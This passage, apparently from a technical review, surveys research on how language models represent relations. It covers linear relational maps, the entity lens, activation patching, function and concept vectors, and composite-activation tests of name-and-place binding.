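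$$\beta W s + b_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i F(s_i) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The first term is the average final state of the examples, so only the second term depends on the subject the map is applied to. If the second term is too small, the average determines the output and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

Suppose the average state for some example countries gives *London* a score of 2.0, *Paris* 1.5 and *Rome* 1.4. France's own term adds 0.4 to *Paris*, and Italy's adds 0.4 to *Rome*. With $\beta = 1$, *Paris* reaches 1.9 for France and *Rome* reaches 1.8 for Italy, so *London* scores highest both times. With $\beta = 3$, they reach 2.7 and 2.6, and both answers are right. The scaling allows the information already present about each country to outweigh the average, without adding any new information.

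### The first results

Hernandez and colleagues found that the maps' predictions matched GPT-J's for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of the 47 relations they tested. For others, such as companies and their chief executives, GPT-J often answered correctly, but they found no linear map that reproduced its answers well.

Three simpler methods did worse. The first decoded the subject's state directly. The second added the average difference between final states and subject states, which is the constant offset of 2013 applied inside a transformer. The third applied the map to the subject's vector before the first layers had processed it. Its weaker performance suggests that the map relies on information that the early layers add to the name.

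They also used the maps to edit the model. If $W$ describes how the subject's state affects the answer, then inverting it should give the change that turns *trumpet* into *guitar*:

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

Here $o'$ is the final state for *Cat Stevens*, who plays the guitar. They add $\Delta s$ to the state at *Miles Davis*, let the model finish, and count a success if its top token is *guitar*. They invert only the directions that $W$ transmits strongly, because a full inverse would be unstable. If $W$ shrinks a direction by a factor of 1,000, the full inverse stretches it by 1,000 and turns a small error into a large change.

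Hernandez and colleagues report that such edits can control the output, so the later layers respond to the directions the map identifies. But a successful edit doesn't show that those directions affect only answers about instruments. The edited state might also make the model answer *guitar* when asked where Miles Davis was born, or keep it from producing his birthplace at all. To rule this out, the tester has to ask other questions about the edited subject.

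### Pairs that occur together often

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues searched the training text for the reason some relations have good maps and others don't. They fitted maps for 25 factual relations at eight stages in the training of two OLMo models, whose training data are public. For each stage, they counted how often each subject had appeared in the same training sequence as its answer. They also included the finished GPT-J.

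They judged the maps mainly by whether edits succeeded, because early in training a model may predict the same token for almost every subject, and a map can match that without using the subject. A relation's average edit success correlated at 0.82 with how often its subjects and answers occurred together, and less strongly with how often the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) occurred on their own.

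Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once a relation's pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The threshold was the same early and late in training, although some relations had good maps below it. Merullo and colleagues could also use the quality of the maps to estimate roughly how often a name occurred in the training data, even for a model they had not used to fit the estimator.

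Something other than frequency may explain the correlation. The model also recalls frequent pairs more accurately, and Merullo and colleagues did not test whether changing the training text would change the maps. Rohweder and colleagues found weaker correlations with faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B: 0.46 for the number of documents that contain both names, and 0.57 for the answer's own frequency. They used a different model, a different count and faithfulness instead of edits, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the 0.82 correlation may not hold for every measure of a good map.

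### Word forms

For word forms, the matrix can often do without the constant. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, turned the pairs in BATS into prompts and compared the full map with $Ws$ alone. The table gives the share of GPT-J's own answers that each reproduced:

| Relations | Matrix alone | Matrix and constant |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations of word form | 90% | 95% |
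| Relations of meaning and fact | 40% | 61% |

Adding only a constant, without a matrix, did badly on word forms. Xia and Kalita tested German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese in Llama-7B. On plurals, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map, which adds the constant, scored 68%. On the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full map 70%. There are few colours, so a constant that favours the common ones can supply much of the answer, whereas each noun has a different plural.

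The 90% depends partly on scoring only the first token. Xia and Kalita checked whether the matrix's top token, at one fixed layer, was the right form or only the stem:

| Relation | Right form | Only the stem | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in *-tion* | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective to noun in *-ness* | 7 | 35 | 6 |

If a noun in *-ness* starts with the same token as its adjective, copying the adjective counts as a match. The *-ness* result is therefore weak evidence that the map forms nouns. The plurals are much more convincing, since the map returned *children* for *child* and *women* for *woman*. It could have returned *child*, because this test, unlike the usual word-vector test, did not exclude the query word. Xia and Kalita tested the maps on pairs they had not used to build them, but reported the best of several layers for each relation, which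 probably raises the scores a little. They did not try any edits.

### Predicting the answer's output vector

A transformer scores each possible next token by comparing its final state with a fixed output vector for that token. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* tests whether a linear probe can map the subject's state directly to the output vector of the answer's first token. Hernandez and colleagues had predicted the final state instead, using only eight examples.

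The probes cover 42 relations and 4,610 subjects, which Claude listed under instructions to skip any subject with an uncertain attribute. Each probe trains on 80% of a relation's subjects and predicts the answers for the remaining 20% by ranking every token in the vocabulary. The table averages the results over five models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Phi-4. Reciprocal rank again gives partial credit when the correct answer ranks near the top but not first.

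| Subjects | Reciprocal rank, input layer | Reciprocal rank, best layer | Right token first, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

The scores beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The clearest figures come from a second experiment on T-REx, a set of facts from Wikipedia, using only facts that each model recalled correctly. The probes ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time in three models, compared with 14–18% for the baseline. In the two Llama models, accuracy was about 85% for the languages a person speaks but only 30–35% for place of birth.

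Because no test subject appears in training, the probes can't have memorised each person's language. But every language may still appear in training, so the split shows only that the probes can assign new subjects to languages they were trained on. The subject's state may also reflect the question. Of the five templates listed for century of birth, four mention centuries, an era or birth before the name, as in "The century in which … was born". With such a template, the early layers can prepare the answer while they process the name. Probing only sentences that start with the name would rule this out.

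These probes show what can be read from a state. To study how a model could use that information, the same paper trains one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects, with up to 16 relations each. It edits a state to change the answer for one relation, then checks that this answer changes and that the answers for the other relations don't. Edits usually pass both checks once the vectors are large enough. When the vectors are slightly too small, 84% of the errors give an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation.

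The network that selects the answer can also work with new facts without further training. When given new subject vectors calculated to contain other random facts, the model answered many questions correctly. This suggests that, in this small setting, the subject's vector stores all the attributes and the rest of the network selects the one asked for. So far, the evidence from real models supports only the claim about storage.

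### Exchanging maps between relations

If each map is specific to one relation, it should fail on the subjects of other relations. Christ and colleagues tested this by cross-evaluation. They applied every map to the subjects of every relation and counted how often it gave that relation's answer, which produced 2,209 scores for 47 relations. Most maps did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another.

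They then added 43 relations chosen to overlap with existing ones and repeated the test. Three of the original relations concern the gender people associate with an occupation, a personal characteristic or a university degree. Each of the maps for these three scored about 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the map fitted for characteristics. The maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, though both scored only around 0.3. Maps for the opposites of adjectives and nouns formed another group, as did maps for relations whose answers are countries.

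The groups did not always match expectations. Relations about gender split into two groups, one for roles such as occupations and one for named people such as authors and athletes. Relations about age did not transfer to each other at all. Christ and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, and concluded that the maps extract broad properties, such as a country or a gender, rather than specific relations.

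Overlap between maps should also make them easy to compress. The 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a compact model with fewer than a million parameters to generate all of them. Its maps scored higher than the separately derived ones, which averaged 0.41, but the comparison favours the compact model because it trained on the true answers, while each derived map used eight examples. On unseen pairs from the extended set, the compact maps scored 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the majority answer. Shared properties can't be the only reason for the compression, because the original 47 relations overlap little and still compress well.

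These scores are not comparable with those of Rohweder and colleagues, although both papers call their measure faithfulness. Christ and colleagues check the map's answer against the true one, while Rohweder and colleagues check it against the model's answer. If the model names the wrong mother for someone and the map gives the same wrong answer, only Rohweder and colleagues would count the map as correct. Hernandez and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by keeping only the facts that the model gets right.

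The gender result is weaker than it looks because there are only two possible answers. A map that always gave the more common one would score at least 0.5, and two maps that mostly output the same gender would be interchangeable even if neither used any information about the occupation or the degree. Transfer between relations whose answers are countries is harder to explain this way, because there are many more possible answers.

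But even that transfer doesn't show that a map fails to select. *Paris* and *sushi* are each linked mainly to one country, so a map that outputs the associated country is right for both capitals and dishes. Neither case tests whether the map can select between two attributes of the same subject.

France does require a choice, since it has a capital, a currency and a language. If the maps for capital and currency both returned *Paris*, they would be reading whatever is prominent in the state at *France*, but if they returned *Paris* and *euro*, they would at least be selecting the right kind of answer. The 47 relations include several about the same countries and several about the same people, and a map that ignored its relation would return the same attribute for all of them. The maps' low scores on relations other than their own therefore count against the crudest subject-property explanation.

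### Predicting a map's success without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues nevertheless found that much of the difference between good and bad maps is predictable from the subjects alone. Their tool, the entity lens, is built like a relation map but uses the prompt "France is known for", which specifies no relation. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate Jacobians under this prompt for eight reference subjects of the same type, such as other countries.
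2. Average them over the reference subjects after applying each to the subject's state, or to the difference between that state and the reference subject's.
3. Decode the result and rank all the tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Find the rank of the answer the model gives when asked about the relation, and take the median over subjects.

They applied it to OLMo-3-7B for the 28 relations whose subjects are named things. A few results show the pattern:

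| Relation | Median rank of the answer in the lens | Faithfulness of the relation map |
|---|---|---|
| City to country | 3 | 0.89 |
| Country to capital | 7 | 0.88 |
| Country to currency | about 31,000 | 0.40 |
| Company to chief executive | about 32,000 | 0.05 |

Across the 28 relations, the rank correlation between the lens and faithfulness was 0.74. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linearly decodable largely because the subject's state already makes the answer prominent.

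The correlation was still 0.76 after removing the effect of how many subjects share each answer, 0.76 after removing that of how common the answer's token is, and 0.78 after removing both. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as all people, gave values between 0.70 and 0.80.

Other results are less stable. Without the correction for predicted spaces in the two relations whose answers are years, the correlation would have been 0.42. Across seven models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74 in OLMo. In Qwen3-8B, decoding the subject's state directly did better than the lens (0.79 against 0.66), and the lens's correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on how the neutral prompt was worded. The prompt used for that model was changed after a low first result. So there is good evidence that the subject's state predicts which maps work, but less evidence that this lens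 is the best way to measure it.

The choice of reference subjects also matters when the lens subtracts their states. For 61 French speakers, the token *French* had a median rank of 47 when the reference subjects spoke other languages. When the reference subjects all spoke French, the median rank was 665, because the subtraction removed what they had in common. Without the subtraction, the median ranks were 64 and 55. The lens without subtraction also predicted faithfulness slightly better in OLMo, at 0.77.

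The prediction fails both when very many subjects share an answer and when very few do. Maps for gender, university and the continent of a landmark did better than the lens predicted. Few names are known for their gender, but a map with only a handful of possible answers can be right even when the answer isn't prominent in the subject. For universities, the answer is often the token "University". Antarctica is the answer for 74% of the landmarks, which makes the continent map's score of 0.92 less impressive and is why Merullo and colleagues left that relation out.

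The maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives did worse than predicted, with faithfulness between 0.05 and 0.07. In these relations, almost every subject has a different answer.

Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation map from 36 combinations, using the same subjects they scored. Selecting this way raises faithfulness, particularly for the countries, where one more correct answer out of 24 adds four percentage points. It is less likely to have produced the correlation, because the lens uses one layer for every relation and has no $\beta$.

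If the map relies on the answer's prominence, individual facts with prominent answers should also be easier to decode. Within a relation, the correlation between the lens and the map had a median of only 0.24 and was sometimes negative. Rohweder and colleagues attribute the low correlations to mistaken identities and uninformative first tokens, which do affect the relations with the lowest correlations. Still, the lens predicts which relations have good maps much better than it predicts which subjects a map will get right.

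### Keeping the subjects and changing the question

The lens shows that prominence matters but not whether a map selects. Rohweder and colleagues tested selection on their 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city. A relation map is the sum of the constant $b_\beta$ and a subject term $\beta W s$, so they could take the constant from one relation and the subject term from the other. They did the same for the sport and the playing position of 24 athletes. The table shows how many right answers each combination gave for the relation that supplied the constant:

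| Subject term | Capital (22) | Largest city (22) | Position (24) | Sport (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same relation | 12 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| From the paired relation | 12 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| From the currency prompt | 6 | 5 | – | – |
| From the neutral prompt | 7 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| From the neutral prompt, for another subject | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

With the constant from the capital relation and the subject term from the largest-city relation, the map still produced 12 capitals. So the constant, which is the same for every country, mostly determines whether the map produces *Canberra* or *Sydney*.

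A constant can do this because it raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount. It can favour names of capitals over names of other cities, but it can't link *Canberra* to Australia. The subject term supplies that link by raising the scores of things associated with Australia, presumably including both cities. This combines the answer-class and subject-property explanations, and the two terms together give *Canberra* because the answer class is capitals rather than cities in general.

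However, the subject term depends on the question. When it came from the currency or neutral prompt, the map found only about half as many capitals and fewer than half as many largest cities. A prompt about cities apparently brings out a country's cities more strongly. Exchanging the maps for capital and currency would be a clearer test of selecting between kinds of answer, but the currency map was too weak for this, giving the right answer for only 1 of 10 countries in this setting. The maps for fathers and mothers, which share 748 subjects and a kind of answer, were also too weak.

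OLMo answered both questions correctly for all 22 countries, but each map was right for only 12. Errors included *Paris* for Ivory Coast and Morocco, *Geneva* for Switzerland, and the country's own name for Kazakhstan. The maps were right for 7 of the 9 original countries but only 5 of the 13 added ones, which are rarer in text. This fits Merullo and colleagues' findings on frequency. Rohweder and colleagues had also chosen $\beta = 3$ by looking at earlier results for some of the same subjects, so even 12 may be slightly too high.

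Arithmetic gives the best evidence that linear maps can distinguish between relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer. Christ and colleagues trained their compact model on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", so that 13 should lead to 19 under one and 10 under the other. No single prominent property of 13 could give both answers. The compact model's maps were right 96% of the time even for relations left out of training. But these maps came from training on the true answers, so they show that a linear map can select the right answer from the language model's states for numbers, not that the language model itself does it this way.

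Even in arithmetic, the constant alone could in principle turn "minus 3" into "plus 6" by favouring larger numbers. It could not turn "previous month" into "next month" in this way. If the two maps had the same matrix, changing the answer for February from January to March would require the new constant to favour March over January. April would require it to favour May over March, and so on round the year, until December required it to favour January over November. No constant can satisfy all of these requirements at once, so if both maps work, their matrices must differ.

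## Intervening on the relation inside the model

A probe can read a relation that no later layer uses. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, the second entry records the relation, and every later layer multiplies that entry by zero. The probe will read the relation perfectly, but changing the entry will not affect the model's output.

Hernandez and colleagues used their linear maps to edit states and checked whether later layers respond to information about the relation. Activation patching instead replaces a state with one the model produced in another run.

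### The patching procedure and its outcomes

The procedure, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe in general form, takes four steps here:

1. Run the model on a donor prompt, "The official language of France is", and save the last token's hidden state at one layer.
2. Run the model on a receiving prompt, "The capital of Japan is", up to the same layer.
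3. Replace the last token's state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Record the answer, then repeat at other layers.

The later layers can still get information from *Japan*, because the patch changes only the last token. The answer therefore indicates what the inserted state carried:

| Answer | What moved |
|---|---|
| *Japanese* | The relation, which the model applied to Japan |
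| *French* | The donor's answer, or the relation and the country together |
| *Tokyo* | Nothing that changed the answer |
| *Paris* | The country without the relation |

The two prompts have to differ in both country and relation. If the donor prompt also concerned Japan, the model would answer *Japanese* whether the patched state encoded the request for a language or the answer itself. In general, a patch can reveal only what differs between the prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching into a prompt about the Colosseum from one about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching between questions about the Colosseum's city and its country locates the parts that select the attribute.

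### When the relation takes effect

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, applied this procedure to four models, using templates for capitals, official languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols. In the first tests, the two prompts differed only in the relation or only in the query word. To move the relation, Agarwal paired a donor prompt for the language of France with a receiving prompt for its capital. To move the query word, Agarwal paired prompts for the capitals of two different countries.

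Agarwal tested every second layer and looked for the first one where more than 40% of the patches succeeded both at that layer and at the next one tested. The last two columns of the table give the shares from the wrong-entity control, at the layer where the relation moved most often. In this control, the two prompts also name different countries, as in the France and Japan example.

| Model (layers) | Relation moves from | Query word moves from | Relation moved | Answer copied |
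|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | layer 6 | layer 18 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | layer 10 | layer 20 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36) | layer 16 | layer 32 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Phi-2 (32) | layer 14 | layer 24 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

The relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before the query word in every model. This order held for every cutoff from 20% to 50%, although at 50% the gap in Llama-3.2-3B shrank to four layers. The wrong-entity control shows that answer copying explains few of the successes in the middle layers, but copying dominates in later layers. When the prompts differed in both relation and query word, the donor's answer began to prevail at layer 18 in the two Llama models, layer 24 in Phi-2 and layer 32 in Qwen.

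The model already holds the country before then, at the country's own token. When Agarwal patched the state at that token in the early and middle layers, the answer changed to the donor's in 90–100% of cases, compared with about 2% when he patched the last token. In the late layers, the figures were 2–4% for the country's token and 88–97% for the last token. So the last token seems to hold a request for a kind of fact at first, and the fact itself later.

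These results also bear on how storage and selection fit together. In the receiving prompt, the model read "The capital of" before it reached *Japan*, but it could still get *Japanese* from the subject's state once the state at the last token indicated a language. The subject's state evidently makes several attributes available, consistent with the subject-property explanation, and the state at the last token helps determine which one the model gives.

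*Japanese* is a slightly awkward example because it is so close to *Japan* that a disrupted model might produce it anyway. Brazil, where the answer is *Portuguese*, would be a better test. In Agarwal's noise control, which used random vectors in place of the donor's state, the model produced the relation's answer or the donor's in at most 0.8% of cases, so disruption is an unlikely explanation overall. In the self-patch control, Agarwal replaced a state with itself and the model kept its original answer at least 99.2% of the time, so the replacement procedure itself does no damage.

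When the donor state came from an unrelated prompt, the model almost never gave the answer expected from moving the relation (at most 3% of cases at any layer). In late layers, it gave the donor prompt's own answer in 92–97% of cases. By then the last token's state is close to a finished answer, so copying it changes the output regardless of the donor prompt's content. A successful patch in a late layer is therefore little evidence about relations.

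### Function vectors and task vectors

Agarwal's donor state comes from one prompt about one country. Two earlier studies extracted vectors meant to encode a relation independently of any particular query word. Both start with prompts that contain solved examples, which mostly determine which of its already learned relations the model applies.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". They saved the state at the last arrow, at a middle layer, and inserted it at the arrow in "Corn →", which has no examples. They used *Plum* as a dummy query so that the saved state couldn't contain anything about corn. With this state, called the task vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, averaged over 18 tasks. With neither the task vector nor examples, accuracy was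 10–20%.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, inserted one head's average into the model's run on the shuffled prompt, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of the averages $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ from the set $A$ of heads with the largest effects across tasks:

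$$v_t = \sum_{h\in A} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, $A$ contained ten heads. Adding the vector to the state at layer 9 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt gave only the query word. For Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how well the vector triggers an ability the model already has.

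Researchers don't yet know exactly how such vectors work. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that function vectors tend to work only when taken from key tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and reports no success using them without examples on Gemma 3 models.

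### Ruling out a class of answers

Like the vector that Merullo and colleagues saved, a function vector might produce the right capital just by favouring a class of answers. When Todd and colleagues decoded the function vector for capitals directly into words, the top five were *Moscow*, *Bangkok*, *Paris*, *London* and *Madrid*. Agarwal's wrong-entity control doesn't exclude this explanation, because a state that favoured languages in general would also change the model's answer from Japan's capital to *Japanese*.

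The shuffled prompts partly control for the possibility that the function vector supplies only the class of answer, because their examples already show that class, such as capitals or plurals. GPT-J scored 5.5% without examples and 39.1% on the shuffled prompts, and adding the function vector to the shuffled prompts raised the score to 90.8%. The vector therefore probably adds more than the answer class, though it could also be reinforcing that class against the mismatched pairs.

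Todd and colleagues tested the idea more directly by building new vectors that favoured the same words. They adjusted a vector until decoding it gave the same probabilities as the function vector for its top 100 tokens, and then used it in the same way:

| Task | Function vector | Vector matching its top 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83% | 58% |
| Singular to plural | 47% | 23% |
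| Word to opposite | 48% | 5% |
| English to French | 45% | 5% |

A list of favoured words has almost no effect on opposites and translations, but it may account for much of the success on capitals. The figure for capitals varied widely between runs. The low scores don't completely rule out the answer-class explanation, because a middle layer could represent "name a past tense" in a form that doesn't decode into past-tense verbs.

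A more convincing control uses two relations that share both their query words and their class of answers. Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of choosing the last item in a list, then inserted the task vector for choosing the first. The model chose the first item 78% of the time. Both items were in the same list, so a general preference for items of that kind can't explain the choice. Todd and colleagues added the function vector for opposites while GPT-J processed the sentence "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". GPT-J then gave the opposite 53% of the time, compared with 2% without the vector. A word's synonyms and opposites are usually the same kind of word, so this vector must do more than favour a class of words.

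Function vectors can form a parallelogram of tasks. Todd and colleagues took the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for copying the last country, and subtracted the one for copying the first. In GPT-J, the resulting vector produced the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten solved examples. A general preference for capitals wouldn't be enough to pick the right one, since every country in the list has a capital. But the same arithmetic reached only 6% for translating the last word into French, where examples gave 45%.

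For the capital-of relation, the equivalent test would take a state from a question about a country's largest city and insert it into "The capital of Australia is". If the model then answered *Sydney*, the state would have carried more specific information than that the answer should be a city.

### Changing the language or the question format

If a vector encodes a relation and not the wording of the prompt, it should still work when the language or format changes. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted translation vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish examples in three small models. Each vector raised the rank of correct translations in other languages too. For *password*, the words that gained most in Gemma-2-2B included Italian, Spanish and Russian ones. Six to eight of the ten most influential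 heads were the same for all the language pairs. Removing a vector's direction from the models' internal states worsened translation in several languages but changed scores on general benchmarks by at most one or two points.

The vectors still work when the language changes partly because they don't specify a language. They seem to carry "translate" more than "translate into French", which is broader than the relation in the examples. The measure is also lenient, as Laiyk and colleagues acknowledge, because a word moving from rank 10,000 to 5,000 counts as a large gain although the model still wouldn't produce it. A vector that favoured foreign words in general could also lift correct translations above English words. Comparing correct translations with unrelated words in the same language would show how much of the gain depends on meaning.

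*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that emotion-classification vectors extracted from five languages point in very similar directions and work across languages.

Changing the question format has a larger effect. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open and multiple-choice questions, whereas vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B, even across relations. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had also found this difference between formats. The model has to write *cold* in one format and the letter of an option in the other,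 so a vector that drives the output has to reflect that difference, even if both formats draw on the same relation.

Opiełka and colleagues therefore looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. To compare it with the function vector, they mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation and tried to steer the model towards the opposite. For the query *salty*, the table shows which token gained most probability in Llama 3.1 70B, in percentage points:

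| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | *sweet*, +56 | *sweet*, +49 |
| Open questions in French | *su*, +31 | *sweet*, +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket, +53 | *sweet*, +35 |

The function vector transferred the language and punctuation of its source along with the relation (*su* is probably the start of *sucré*), while the concept vector transferred only the relation. But concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, and patching heads one at a time did not identify the heads that make them up. In each of the four models, the top ten heads for the two kinds of vector had at most one in common. The clearest representation of the relation was therefore not the one that mainly produced the answers.

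A model can use different attention heads for two prompts that ask for the same thing. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared solved examples with written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Both methods gave working function vectors, but their top 20 heads had only 7 in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models. A vector that fails in a new format therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the relation there, because the model may be using different heads.

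### What interventions can miss

Patching can also put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself. Suppose its natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1,0) with the second coordinate of (0,1) gives (1,1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such departures in all three common kinds of intervention they tested. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and if that pathway produces the expected answer, the experiment will seem to confirm the wrong mechanism.

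Copying a whole state, as Agarwal did, reduces this risk because the model produced that state in another run. The combination is still unnatural, since the last-token state from a prompt about France's language never normally follows "The capital of Japan". Adding a function vector may create a state that the model wouldn't produce in any run.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the problem by planting hidden routes in four models. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention. They then trained a search method to find a direction in the hidden state that would switch the model's answer between *he* and *she*. When the planted routes pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the method's successes depended mainly on those routes. Checking how far the altered state lay from natural ones didn't help, because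 on this task successes through a planted route tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were.

In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no successful whole-state patch that relied on neurons outside their normal range. This result is reassuring for Agarwal's method, though Liu and Chen's tasks concerned grammar, pronouns and names instead of stored facts. Their check can also miss patches that succeed through the wrong route. It caught 80–94% of these when planted routes drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

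Interventions can also miss a component that does help carry the relation. Inserting a state tests whether it is sufficient to change the answer, while disrupting it tests whether the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. Inserting one head's output does nothing if two heads must both carry the relation, and disrupting one head does nothing if the other is enough on its own. Some heads become active only when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backups restore about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling a head that normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score would lower that score by only about 3.

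*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of method and measure can also change the result. A small effect in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind concept vectors may be a backup. To test this, one could disable the function-vector heads and check whether disrupting the concept-vector heads then has a larger effect.

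## Testing relations that only the prompt states

*Paris* is hard to interpret as an answer partly because it appeared near *France* very often in the model's training data. A tester can avoid this problem by making up a relation and stating it only in the prompt. For example, a prompt might state "Alice has daughter Beth" and then ask for Beth's mother. The tester draws the names at random, and the next prompt may give Beth a different mother, so any association between the names from pretraining can help only by luck. Made-up names such as *axs* also remove chance associations, such as those between a famous mother and daughter.

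The design also weakens the other two rival explanations. All the people in the prompt have the same kind of name, so a model can't find the right one just by predicting a name. The state at *Beth* can make *Alice* prominent only if the model stored that information there while reading the prompt. *Alice* could still become prominent whichever relation the question asks for, so the tester should also ask for Alice's mother, whom the prompt doesn't identify. A model that merely links the two names would answer *Beth*.

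### Shortcuts in the prompt

The prompt itself creates new shortcuts. Suppose it reads "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." A model could answer questions about this family with several rules that ignore the word *daughter*:

| Shortcut | Question and rule that works | Counterbalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Beth's mother: the name where the facts begin | Vary the length of the text before the facts and the answer's place in them |
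| Order of mention | Beth's mother: whoever came just before Beth | Reverse the sentences, or write "Beth has mother Alice" |
| Recency | Beth's daughter: the last name | Ask about early and late facts equally often |
| Nearby tokens | Beth's mother: the name closest to the first *Beth* | Put someone in between, as in "Alice, who knows Dora, has daughter Beth" |
| Repetition | Carol's mother: the only name that occurs twice | Mention everyone equally often |

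Counterbalancing stops a rule based on order from working across the whole test, but an average score can still hide a strong bias toward one order. Papers should therefore report the scores for each order separately.

### A tag on one person or a place in a structure

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 open models on prompts that state two links among three people or things. The 14 tasks include family trees, comparisons of age and height, and networks of genes that activate or repress each other. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer links that the prompt didn't state, such as who Carol's grandmother was, and they did equally well with made-up names.

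One hypothesis is that the model stores a relation as a tag on one person. When it reads *Beth*, it would add something like "has mother Alice" to the state at that token. This idea comes from research on facts learned in pretraining, where the state at a subject's name seems to collect the subject's attributes. The rival hypothesis is that the model represents the family structure without names and separately records which name fills each place.

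To tell these apart, Qin and colleagues built composite activations, which they call mosaics. The method extends activation patching to all the layers at a token:

1. Run the model on "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol" and save the states at every token and layer.
2. Do the same for "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona".
3. In the first set, replace the states at the first *Beth* with those at the first *Eve*.
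4. Hold this mosaic fixed while the model reads a question, and record the probability of each answer.

Gemma-3-27B named Alice as Eve's mother, and the mosaic gave Daisy almost no extra probability. If Eve's states carried the tag "has mother Daisy", the model would have named Daisy. The model also named Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second sentence's states came from a prompt about Beth, so it must have matched Eve to the person in that sentence by something other than her name. When asked for Alice's daughter, it divided the probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names now occupied the same place. Qin and colleagues drew new names for each of 50 trials and found similar patterns in every task and model, provided the model could do the task.

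They then tested whether a name and its place simply add up:

$$\text{state} \approx \text{name part} + \text{place part}$$

Qin and colleagues recorded the models' states for Daisy once as the first person in the chain and once as the last, then subtracted one set of states from the other. If the formula holds, this cancels Daisy's name and leaves only the change of place. Adding the difference to Alice's states and subtracting it from Carol's made the models answer as if Alice and Carol had swapped places. This is the parallelogram of 2013, with a name and a place as its two sides. Where models could do the task, the swap failed only on orderings such as comparisons of age. They suspect that it failed there because tokens after the names had kept copies of the old information.

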